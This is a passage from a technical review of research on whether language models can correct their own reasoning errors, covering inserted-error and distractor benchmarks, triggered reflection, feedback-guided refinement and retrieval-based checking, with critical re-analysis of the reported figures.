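2. They disturbed it in one of seven ways. Two were meant to be harmless: a correct step written by another model, and a paraphrase of everything so far. Two added noise: random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three added a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic.
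3. The same model continued from that point eight times.
4. The model counted as having recovered if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

In one problem, placing a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a result 12 less than nine times the original number. The equation is 500 + *n* = 9*n* − 12, so *n* is 64. The researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. A 14-billion-parameter model responded that this was "not quite right" and returned to the conditions in the problem. When they instead inserted a passage about slavery and the American Civil War, its reasoning identified the problem as one about a two-digit number and returned to it.

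Most models recovered almost every time, in mathematics and in smaller sets of science and logic problems. Disturbances early in the chain did more damage than later ones, and larger models generally recovered better. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five successive wrong steps separated by some reasoning.

Von Recum and colleagues also had one model continue a disturbed reasoning chain that another had begun. The table shows the share of problems on which the second model recovered from a disturbance at the 30% point.

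| Chain continued by | Begun by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Begun by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Begun by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3% | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1% | 98.4% | 99.3% |

Recovery depended almost entirely on which model continued the answer. When a strong model wrote the opening, the smallest model's recovery rate rose by only about two points. Some of the smallest model's failures may also be due to ordinary variation between attempts.

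Tsui's experiments showed that ordinary models do worse with errors in their own text. Von Recum and colleagues compared how well models find the first mistake in someone else's reasoning. The fairest comparison is between the reasoning and ordinary versions of Qwen3-30B. The reasoning version found 76.8% of the mistakes in logical deduction, while the ordinary version found 57.2%. In word sorting, the reasoning version found 50.8% and the ordinary version 2.8%. They were almost equal on multi-step arithmetic, at 76.4% and 76.0% respectively. Training in long reasoning therefore seems to help a model find errors on some tasks, but finding errors in another text is easier to test than recovering from one's own.

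### Expressed doubt and the cost of recovery

After a disturbance, the models often wrote something like "wait" or "let me check". Von Recum and colleagues had a model classify the next 20 sentences and compared them with undisturbed reasoning. In undisturbed reasoning, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. After noise or an error, the share expressing doubt rose sharply, then returned to normal within about five sentences. It was slightly higher in attempts that ended with the right answer.

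Paraphrasing the earlier reasoning instead removed its expressions of doubt, and the model continued in the more assertive style, expressing doubt in only 7.6% of sentences. Accuracy fell more consistently than after any other disturbance, even though the paraphrase was meant to preserve the content. The researchers conclude that doubt is a central means of recovery. But paraphrasing also changes many other features of the text, so the result doesn't show that the loss of doubt caused the drop in accuracy.

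They tested the idea more directly by adding "Wait" after each disturbance in the logic problems. At the 10% point, the models then recovered from an unrelated line of reasoning 20.5 percentage points more often. Recovery from a wrong step or a false fact rose by only about one point, because most models already recovered from such errors.

The same test partly fills a gap in Tsui's experiments, which added "Wait" only after errors. When the inserted step was correct, adding "Wait" changed the recovery rate by between −0.04 and +0.57 points, so an unnecessary "Wait" did no measurable harm in the middle of a chain. It may do more harm after a finished answer, because the model then has to decide whether to replace that answer.

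The models also needed extra reasoning to recover. Based on the published figures for nine models, the median increase in the length of the reasoning was 16% after a wrong step, 20% after a false fact and 158% after an irrelevant Wikipedia paragraph, though the paragraph should have been the easiest insertion to recognize. The paper's averages are higher because Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote about five times as much as before, even when the inserted step was correct.

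### Distractors that are present from the start

Reasoning models look much less well protected than these results suggest when they are tested on NoisyBench, which Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Lost in the Noise*. The test combines 11 datasets that cover answering from documents, reasoning, tool use, and aspects of model behaviour such as social bias. Each of the 2,766 questions appears in four versions: without a distractor, with a random document, with an irrelevant chat history, and with a hard distractor, which a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

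Lee and colleagues tested seven reasoning models. The table compares their accuracy on four datasets with no distractor and with a hard distractor. MultihopRAG and Musique require facts from several documents. The last column shows how much each model's average over all 11 datasets fell.

| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA | MultihopRAG | Musique | Reported fall in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7% → 83.2% | 84.4% → 69.8% | 84.0% → 33.0% | 87.3% → 37.4% | 38.3% |
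| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3% → 70.0% | 79.0% → 68.2% | 77.0% → 31.0% | 82.0% → 45.5% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.0% → 41.4% | 81.6% → 76.3% | 70.0% → 63.3% | 80.0% → 67.2% | 34.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% → 90.0% | 78.2% → 73.2% | 77.0% → 72.4% | 85.0% → 64.3% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning) | 56.0% → 45.2% | 71.0% → 60.3% | 65.0% → 28.0% | 75.0% → 22.2% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (reasoning) | 82.7% → 59.3% | 66.7% → 60.7% | 75.8% → 29.0% | 70.0% → 16.2% | 43.9% |
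| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 41.0% → 26.7% | 30.0% → 27.4% | 73.0% → 26.0% | 60.0% → 8.1% | 80.6% |

The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 80%, comes from the last row and depends heavily on how the researchers averaged the scores. They used the harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so a single score near zero can pull the average down sharply. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score on retail customer-service tasks fell from 10.2% to 0.8%, and the 0.8% score accounts for more than 70% of the sum of reciprocals. With an ordinary average, the model's accuracy falls from 48.5% to 26.8%, a drop of 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the drop is 29% instead of 38%. These are still large losses. All seven models date from 2025, so newer models may lose less.

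Random text also lowered scores, though for most models by less than hard distractors did. In the paper's results for BBQ, a test of social bias, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94.0% to 90.0% with random documents and to 60.5% with hard distractors. The paper's text wrongly attributes the drop to 60.5% to random distractors.

### More reasoning and worse answers

Lee and colleagues also report that more computation leads to worse results in noisy contexts. They sorted the questions by how closely the distractor resembled the question. As the resemblance increased, the models wrote more reasoning and answered fewer questions correctly. The distractor's length did not explain the extra reasoning.

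This is a correlation, and a confusing distractor can both lengthen the reasoning and cause the error. Showing that the extra reasoning itself does harm would require an experiment that varies how much a model may write while keeping the question and distractor the same. Without such an experiment, the result is weak evidence that a reflection turn would fail merely because it adds computation.

Lee and colleagues also tested the models in a workflow that let them plan in several steps and call tools such as a document search. The workflow raised accuracy when there were no distractors but lowered it when there were. The researchers suggest that a model may draw a partial conclusion from a distractor and then treat it as established in later steps. A reflection turn could lead to the same error, since the first answer becomes part of the context.

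### Why the two results differ

Models recovered almost completely from inserted errors in von Recum and colleagues' tests, but similar models lost a large part of their accuracy on NoisyBench. The choice of questions explains some of the difference. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had solved, while NoisyBench includes many that a model solves only some of the time. Even a random document lowered accuracy on NoisyBench's AIME 2025 questions by 6 to 23 points, whereas a random Wikipedia paragraph inserted in the middle of a reasoning chain seldom prevented recovery on von Recum and colleagues' easier problems.

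The position of the interference also matters. An inserted error usually followed sound reasoning that the model had written itself, so it conflicted with that reasoning. A distractor in the prompt can influence the first step, before the model has anything to compare it with. This is consistent with the finding that early disturbances do more harm, and with Feng and colleagues' results on early corrections. When a whole draft is wrong, the model also has no sound early steps to return to.

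How well rechecking works also depends on the task. A model can check a doubtful step in a calculation by redoing it. On MultihopRAG and Musique, however, the answer depends on facts in the documents, and a model may have no independent way to tell a relevant passage from one that only looks relevant. The median loss from hard distractors was 46 points on MultihopRAG and about 11 on AIME 2025, though DeepSeek-R1-0528 was an exception and lost far more on AIME 2025. Built-in checking therefore seems to work best when the model could solve the problem anyway and the error contradicts something it can derive.

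### The remedies tested in NoisyBench

The remedies Lee and colleagues tested were a prompt designed for finding information in long contexts, three methods that rewrite or organize the context, fine-tuning on examples with distractors, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful responses. They did not test a reflection turn. The prompt and the context methods helped little, and fine-tuning usually lowered accuracy. The context methods sometimes deleted information the task required, which also happens with rewriting in simpler settings.

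Reinforcement learning worked better, particularly when it rewarded the model for finding the right evidence as well as for its final answer. The model had to copy or paraphrase helpful information into a marked part of its reasoning. To score this evidence, a second model compared it with a passage known to be helpful.

Hard distractors lower R1-Distill-Llama-8B's unweighted average across the 11 scores from 48.5% to 26.8%. With the distractors still present, training on final answers alone raises the average to 39.7%, and adding the extra reward raises it to 42.4%. These gains recover about 60% and 72% of the loss. Part of this is general improvement, since the trained model scored 38.1% on GPQA with hard distractors, compared with 30.0% before training without distractors.

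The other models gained less. The paper reports a gain of 55.4% for Qwen3-4B with random documents, but this is based on an average score of 55.5, which does not match the 11 published scores. The harmonic mean of those scores is about 44.7, which makes the gain 25%.

### Forcing a second attempt

If reasoning models often fail to correct themselves, a program could ask them to reconsider. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compares models' own changes of direction with second attempts triggered by the researchers. The researchers trained small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning and tested them on mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. They used GPT-4o to identify changes of direction, counting only those with both an explicit cue such as "wait" and a real change of plan.

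Spontaneous changes occurred in about 6% of responses. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 2.57% of responses with a change and 16.44% of those without one. This comparison is misleading because more than 80% of the changes came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a change. On mathematics alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%. Comparing responses to the same problem reduced the gap to about eight percentage points.

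Even that gap does not show that changing direction causes errors. A model is more likely to change direction when its first plan is failing, so the change may be a result of that failure. The researchers also interpret it this way.

The triggered test is stronger evidence because every question received the same treatment. After the model answered once, the researchers queried it again with the same settings and added the cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The revision rates below are calculated from the published counts, whose totals match those for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The last column shows the average ratio that simply answering again would produce.

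| | First attempt | Second attempt | *h* | *b* | *b*/*h* | Ratio from answering again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 32.2% | 40.6% | 22.8% | 23.3% | 1.02 | 0.48 |
| Cryptic crosswords | 9.7% | 10.2% | 62.0% | 7.2% | 0.12 | 0.11 |

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the second attempt corrected wrong answers at about the same rate as it spoiled right ones. Accuracy rose by more than eight points because the model had started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. The ratio of the correction rate to the spoiling rate was still well above that of resampling, so the cue or the extra work did more than produce another random answer. On the crosswords, the second attempt was hardly better than resampling.

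The models could use at most 750 tokens per response on mathematics, so the gain may not carry over to a model that has already reasoned at length. DeepSeek-R1 is one such model, and it gained nothing from revision on MalAlgoQA.

### Rechecking only when the model is uncertain

A second attempt might do less harm if the program requested it only for doubtful answers. One measure of doubt is entropy, which describes how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

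*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each token. The entropy is 1 bit if two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and about 0.08 bits if one has 0.99 and the other 0.01. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro averaged the entropy over each first response and treated the fifth of responses with the highest averages as uncertain.

Even in the uncertain responses, spontaneous changes of direction did not reliably help. On mathematics, responses with a change were still 7.4 points less accurate than those without one. The triggered second attempt, however, brought larger gains when entropy was high.

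The identity for one reflection turn offers a simple explanation. If the revision rates on MATH-500 applied to every group of questions, a second attempt would help wherever initial accuracy was below *b*/(*b* + *h*), or about 51%. It would raise accuracy by about 19 points in a group where the model began at 10%, and lower it by about 4 where the model began at 60%. High entropy would then be useful because the model tends to get those questions wrong, even if it were no better at correcting them. In practice, the model would probably correct a smaller share of its wrong answers on harder questions, which would reduce the benefit.

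This also suggests that the method could fail when a distractor makes the model confidently wrong, because the model rechecks only when it is uncertain. In NoisyBench, entropy rose as Lee and colleagues added up to ten hard distractors, so uncertainty is at least a partial sign of interference. They did not use it to trigger a second attempt.

### Interrupting a weak line of reasoning

A program can also step in before the model has finished. Zeng, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Reflective Confidence*, did this with Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025. The largest version of the test worked as follows:

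1. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. From the lowest confidence in each, the program set a threshold at the 10th percentile.
2. The model began 16 more solutions while the program tracked its confidence, averaged over a window of recent tokens.
3. If confidence fell below the threshold, the program paused the solution and showed the model the problem, the unfinished reasoning and a request to find and correct errors.
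4. The program added the correction to the unfinished reasoning, and the model continued from there.

Earlier work had discarded solutions at that point. Zeng and colleagues compared discarding them with reflection and with restarting from the last sentence without any criticism. The third column gives the share of interrupted solutions that ended with the right answer.

| Response to low confidence | Accuracy | Interrupted solutions that ended right | Tokens, millions |
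|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 73.3% | | 15.6 |
| Restart from the last sentence | 76.7% | 35.4% | 16.5 |
| Reflect and continue | 83.3% | 65.8% | 18.0 |

An ordinary vote over 32 complete solutions scored 70.0% and used 16.7 million tokens. Reflection beat voting with only about 8% more computation, which is one of the few such results. But AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so these scores correspond to 21, 22, 23 and 25 correct answers. Reflection solved two more problems than restarting did, on one benchmark with one model.

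The restart was also a weak baseline because it kept everything before the last sentence, including any earlier mistake that had caused the loss of confidence. Restarting from the question alone would be a better comparison. The share of interrupted solutions that ended with the right answer doesn't measure correction, because some would have ended right without the interruption.

The published definition of confidence appears to contain a mistake. It averages the log-probabilities of the *k* most likely tokens and treats a higher value as more confident. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, this average is −0.69 in natural logarithms. For 0.99 and 0.01, it is −2.31, so the even split counts as more confident. The text probably omits a minus sign, because a program that followed the formula as written would interrupt the model when it was most certain.

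### Training on misleading descriptions

Training can also directly target useful reflection. In *MIRA*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to recover from false descriptions of an image. A model first described the parts of the image that mattered to a question. GPT-5.4 then changed details to make the description point to a wrong answer. The researchers kept only the cases in which a checker without access to the image answered correctly from the original description and wrongly from the altered one.

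About a third of the training examples had a false description at the start of the model's own response, and the rest were ordinary questions. In half of the attempts at each question with a false description, the researchers added a sentence such as "Wait, I may have misinterpreted the image." The model received its main reward for a right answer, and a smaller one if it had also rejected the false details.

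Across four sets of mathematics problems with images, the new method raised the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 50.2% to 57.2%, only 1.6 points above the 55.6% reached by ordinary reinforcement learning without false descriptions. Training with false descriptions but without the "Wait" sentences or the reward for corrections did not help, with a score of 55.1%. Yin and colleagues suggest that the model then learned to ignore the description and answer directly. Adding a "Wait" sentence to every attempt worked less well than adding it to half, perhaps because the model could no longer compare attempts with and without it.

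In a controlled test, most of the improvement from training was general rather than specific to misleading context. Accuracy on questions with a false description rose from 19.5% in the original model to 50.7% after training, while accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 43.5% to 68.7%. The gain was therefore only 6 points larger on the misleading questions. The trained model was still 18 points less accurate on those than on the ordinary ones, so the recovered share of 1.30 does not mean that training gave complete protection. These comparisons are approximate because the researchers sampled the two groups of questions separately.

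Training also made the model reflect more on ordinary questions. On MathVerse, a test of 3,940 mathematics problems with images, it reflected in 15.8% of its responses, compared with 8.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. When it reflected, it was correct 69.8% of the time, compared with 57.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning. False corrections rose from 12 to 42, but overall accuracy improved from 51.5% to 53.8%, or about 90 more correct answers.

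## Rechecking with new evidence or feedback

Training can help a model use what it knows better, but no recheck can recover a fact that neither the model nor its context contains. Researchers therefore often recommend external feedback, such as a reviewer's comment, a search result or the output of a program. Models usually correct more errors with such feedback than when they are simply asked again. But the feedback may be wrong, the model may not use it, and some checks only compare the answer with the source that misled the model.

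### Feedback from a grading checklist

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares giving a model specific feedback on its answer with only asking it to refine the answer, using 1,000 problems from 11 domains. About a third are math problems, and others come from sources such as the California bar exam and South Korean university essay tests. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes/no questions, such as whether an essay correctly identifies the main phenomenon in a passage. For most problems, language models wrote the checklist from a reference answer and the researchers reviewed it.

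After its first answer, a model had four more turns. In self-refinement, it could revise the answer or stop. In guided refinement, it received the checklist items that its last answer had failed, according to GPT-4.1. An answer passed only if it met every item. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed.

| Model | Setting | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
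| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Self | 29.5 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| | Guided | 29.5 | 76.4 | 87.9 | 92.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | Self | 27.5 | 28.3 | 29.2 | 29.5 | 29.1 |
| | Guided | 27.5 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 76.9 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Self | 18.7 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| | Guided | 18.7 | 81.7 | 94.3 | 97.2 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Self | 8.1 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| | Guided | 8.1 | 57.6 | 77.7 | 86.6 | 91.4 |
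| Llama-3.1-70B | Self | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| | Guided | 4.7 | 43.2 | 59.2 | 66.9 | 69.7 |

Self-refinement added no more than 2.6 points for any of the 34 models, while guided refinement often added more than 60. The paper's abstract is too broad in claiming near-perfect results for commercial models and large open ones. Only DeepSeek-R1 passed 90% among the open models with at least 70 billion parameters, and GPT-5, a commercial model, reached only 79.0%.

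The all-or-nothing score can hide progress by weaker models. If a model's chance of meeting each of ten independent items rose from 60% to 70%, its pass rate would rise only from 0.6% to 2.8%.

The guided feedback also consists of the items that determine the score, so giving it to a model is like showing a student the parts of the marking scheme they missed. The result shows that many models can follow accurate feedback, but a user without a reference answer may not be able to write feedback that good.

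In another condition, the model received the whole checklist without learning which items it had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose to 70.7% in the second turn, not far below the 76.4% it reached when told which items it had failed. Llama-3.1-70B's rose to 45.0%, slightly above its guided score. Knowing the failed items mattered more in later turns. By the fifth turn, Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 75.8% with the whole checklist and 94.7% with the failed items.

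Lee, Kim and colleagues conclude that the models can refine their answers but have difficulty identifying what needs fixing. The models may also have lacked information about what a complete answer had to include. As in the concept-list task of Huang and colleagues, a fair baseline would be a first answer written with the checklist already in the prompt.

When the researchers gave feedback on only half of the checklist, models handled those items well but still struggled with the rest, so specific feedback did not lead them to recheck the whole answer thoroughly. In self-refinement, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 69.7% fewer reasoning tokens after its first turn. On a probability problem about throwing balls into boxes, it first tried several approaches, but by the third turn it only checked whether its existing solution was consistent.

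### When models do not use accurate feedback

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested whether models make full use of good feedback. They gave five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, up to ten rounds on each question:

1. The model answers. If the answer is right, the process ends.
2. If it is wrong, GPT-4.1 mini receives the model's attempts, the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. It writes feedback on which steps were wrong or how to reach the right answer.
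3. A program masks the correct final answer if the feedback contains it.
4. The model tries again with all its earlier answers and the feedback in its context.

The feedback drew on the known answer, and accuracy could not fall because of oracle stopping, which ends the attempts once an answer is correct. Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below the researchers' estimate of what a model would score if it used all the feedback. Even the best models stayed 15% to 25% below that target on AIME 2024 and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA.

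With more detailed feedback, Llama-4-Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems, 26.7 points more than when it learned only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, it scored 96.5% with the detailed feedback and 85.9% without it. The 85.9% is surprising, because a program that tried each of the four options in turn would get every question right within four attempts. The models often repeated the same one or two wrong options. Having a model write 25 answers in each round and discarding those already known to be wrong improved the results, but they still fell short of the target.

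Jiang and colleagues used another model to classify Claude 3.7 Sonnet's remaining errors. On the four tasks they report, the classifying model attributed 62.8% to 100% of these errors to Claude's failure to use clear feedback. Some of these percentages seem to be based on very few questions. For example, the GPQA figures for the extended-thinking version, 85.7% and 14.3%, would fit six errors of one kind and one of another.

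One example also suggests that the feedback was sometimes less useful than the classification implies. Llama-4-Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution and chose wheat, which the answer key counts as wrong. The feedback was to consider which crop came first, but it included no date or other fact that ruled out wheat. The model chose wheat again. Jiang and colleagues count this as resistance, but the feedback gave the model little information except that its answer was wrong. Feedback on a factual question may not add much if it can't reveal the fact.

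The researchers found no clear link between resistance to feedback and the model's confidence, the familiarity of the topic or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Since all the feedback followed wrong answers, the study can't show whether models would also resist bad feedback on right answers.

### Recognizing a good correction

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compares revisions made with and without user feedback. Gemini 3 Flash inserted errors into answers to 500 difficult prompts, for example by reversing cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail, and wrote simulated user feedback about each error. Two models then revised the answers.

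| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

The smaller model gained more from feedback. Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage on the planted errors because it had created them and written the feedback. The results for real conversations are less certain because the automatic judge agreed poorly with human reviewers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

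Don-Yehiya and colleagues then tested whether a model can recognize a good correction. They took planted errors that Qwen3-8B had fixed only with feedback, and asked Gemini 3 Flash to choose between the revisions made with and without it. Gemini chose the corrected revision in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the error without feedback, but in 72.2% of cases where it had also needed feedback. A model that lacks the knowledge to correct an error may therefore also struggle to judge someone else's correction.

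### Checking an answer with search or code

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, proposed an early method that lets a model gather its own evidence. For factual questions, it works as follows:

1. The model writes an answer with its reasoning.
2. It writes a search query to check whether the answer is plausible and true. A program returns up to 400 characters from the top result, and the model can search again, with at most seven interactions.
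3. The model writes a critique that draws on the results.
4. It answers again with the question, the earlier answer and the critique in its context.
5. The process repeats for up to three corrections, or until two corrections in a row leave the answer unchanged.

The table shows ChatGPT's accuracy on 500 questions from each of three datasets. One of them, AmbigNQ, contains questions that can have more than one meaning. Gou and colleagues also ran a version that corrected only wrong answers. Comparing it with the ordinary version gives the rough estimates of *h* and *b* for rechecking with search.

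| | One answer | Vote over ten | Recheck, no search | Recheck with search | *h* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 51.8% | 52.6% | 55.2% | 62.0% | 15% | 37% |
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 75.4% | 73.5% | 75.1% | 8% | 30% |
| HotpotQA | 32.7% | 35.8% | 33.1% | 40.3% | 12% | 17% |

Search raised accuracy on all three datasets, and on two of them it clearly beat a vote over ten answers. A vote can't supply a fact the model lacks. But even with search, the model changed an estimated 8% to 15% of its right answers to wrong ones. On TriviaQA, where it already answered most questions correctly, these losses cancelled most of the gain.

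Some of the benefit may come from the search results rather than the recheck. ReAct, which searches while it works towards its first answer, scored 39.1% on HotpotQA, only 1.2 points below CRITIC. On AmbigNQ, however, it scored only 52.0%.

For mathematics, the model wrote a Python program and the tool ran it. On GSM8K, rechecking with the program's output or error messages raised accuracy from 72.5% to 78.2%, but rechecking without them also raised it to 77.0%. Running a program can reveal a crash or an implausible result, but not that a working program is doing the wrong calculation. In the bakery example, a program that computed (12 + 5) × 8 would run without error and return 136.

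### Grading documents before the model answers

Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, moved the check to an earlier stage. Like filtering a wrong draft, their method changes the context before the model answers. A small model with 0.77 billion parameters scores each retrieved document for relevance, usually ten per question. The system then does one of three things:

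- If at least one document scores above an upper threshold, it keeps the relevant passages.
- If every document scores below a lower threshold, it discards them all and searches the web.
- Otherwise, it combines the relevant passages with web results.

For PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, places and works, the thresholds are 0.59 and −0.99 on a scale from −1 to 1. Yan and colleagues prefer pages from sources such as Wikipedia because a web search can return unreliable information. They trained the grader to distinguish passages about a question's subject from other search results, so it learned to judge relevance rather than truth.

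In *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yalavarthi (2026) rebuilt the system with freely available components. On 1,385 PopQA questions about little-known subjects, grading the documents raised accuracy from 51.4% to 54.4%. Yalavarthi then measured how much each word affected the grader's score in nine examples.

The grader's scores depended mainly on matching names. When the question was about Henry Feilden's occupation, the word "Henry" raised the score of an article about him and lowered the score of a text about mitochondria. But the grader gave a low score to a correct document for "Who directed Titanic?" Nine examples from one run are limited evidence, though the results on questions about people's religion are consistent with them. The grader usually accepted at least one document for these questions, but only 5.0% of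 the answers were right, which could happen if the documents were about the right person but didn't contain the required fact.

Adding a Wikipedia search when the grader was unsure raised accuracy on those questions from 19.3% to 23.0%, but accuracy over all questions fell from 54.4% to 53.2%. The gain on the uncertain questions was 3.7 points, not the 4.7 that the paper reports. It amounts to about 14 more right answers, so about 30 other answers must have become wrong, unless the two runs differed in some other way.

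### Repairing citations

A relevant document can still fail to support the sentence that cites it. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineRef*, trained models with 7 billion parameters to find and repair such errors in long answers. They built the training examples in three steps:

1. The model wrote an answer with citations to retrieved passages.
2. Two smaller models checked each citation. They marked it as a mismatch if the passage did not support the sentence, as irrelevant if it supported the sentence but had nothing to do with the question, and otherwise as correct.
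3. A stronger model, such as GPT-4o, rewrote the answer using these labels. The researchers kept the result only if both the answer and its citations had improved.

The model first learned from these examples and from its own successful corrections. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for accurate error labels, good answers and corrections at least as good as the first attempt.

On ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers, one trained model included 38.6% of the expected facts in its first attempts and 43.1% in its corrections. The citation score, which combines how many citations are useful with how well they support the answer, rose from 77.4 to 84.7. Part of the gain in facts only made up for a weak first attempt, since the same base model had reached 40.2% without this training and an earlier training method without a correction step had reached 41.7%.

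Peng and colleagues also replaced one retrieved passage with a fluent one that was irrelevant to the question. The two other training methods they tested lost a lot of accuracy, while FineRef kept a clear lead over both. This is good evidence that learning to identify irrelevant citations helps in a noisy context. But the added passage was irrelevant rather than false, and none of the three labels depends on whether a passage is true.

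### Three ways to check a false passage

In an invented example, a user asks when a footbridge opened. The right answer is 1913, but the retrieved passage gives 1931, with two digits reversed. The model answers "1931" and cites the passage. The table shows what would probably happen after three different requests.

| Request | What the model compares | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck your answer | The answer with the passage and its own memory | It keeps 1931 unless it remembers 1913 or notices a contradiction |
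| Match each claim to a passage | The answer with the same passage | It marks 1931 as supported |
| Search again without relying on the first source | The passage with a second source | It finds 1913 and sees that the sources conflict |

Checking the claim against the passage can't expose the false year, because the model copied 1931 from that passage and the two would match whether or not the year was right. The check can catch other errors, such as the model miscopying 1931 as 1937. FineRef's rules would label the citation correct, since the passage supports the sentence and is relevant to the question. A grader that looks for matching names would probably accept the passage too.

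A second search can expose the error, but only if the new source doesn't depend on the first. Suppose each source is wrong 10% of the time, and two independent sources that are both wrong give the same wrong year 10% of the time. If the first source is wrong, an independent second source will contradict it 99% of the time. If half of the second sources just copy the first, that falls to 49.5%.

Copying also makes agreement less reassuring. If two independent sources agree, the chance that both are wrong is about 0.1%, but this rises to about 5.6% if half of the second sources are copies. A search query that includes "1931" could also favour pages that repeat the mistake, and in CRITIC the model writes its queries with its first answer already in the context.

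Finding a conflict doesn't show which source is right. With these numbers, the first source is wrong in only 52% of the cases where two independent sources disagree, and always accepting the second would leave accuracy at 90%. To choose between them, the model needs more evidence, such as an original record of the opening or further independent sources. With three independent sources in total, at least two would give the right year 97.2% of the time.

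### Wrong evidence and the cost of checking

If a model always adopts the answer in the new evidence, its final accuracy will equal the accuracy of that evidence. A search that is right 90% of the time would then help a model that starts at 80% accuracy and harm one that starts at 95%. Plausible but misleading evidence can lower accuracy much more, as the medical passages in MedQA-Followup did for Claude Sonnet 4.

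Giving the feedback model the right answer doesn't guarantee good feedback either. In one law question from Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a homeowner had missed two insurance payments before her house burned down. Her best argument was that the insurer's duty to pay did not expressly depend on those payments. The model, which had the correct answer, generated feedback emphasizing that such a duty typically does depend on them, which led away from the right option. Faulty feedback accounted for 25% to 31% of the errors that remained on TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro.

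Getting better evidence usually takes more computation. A bare recheck takes one extra call to the model, and matching claims to passages takes one call for the whole answer or one for each claim. A second retrieval takes at least a search and two calls, one to write the query and one to compare the sources. Corrective RAG uses a much smaller model to grade the documents, so the main model still answers only once. FineRef's model does everything in one response, but it writes the answer twice.

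Repeated feedback can require far more computation. Jiang and colleagues' attempt to avoid repeated mistakes used ten rounds with 25 answers each, which could mean about 250 answers to a single question. In RefineBench, having GPT-4.1 grade Gemini 2.5 Pro's guided revisions cost only about three cents per problem. But writing most of the checklists required a reference answer, and a user who already has one seldom needs the model to recheck its answer.
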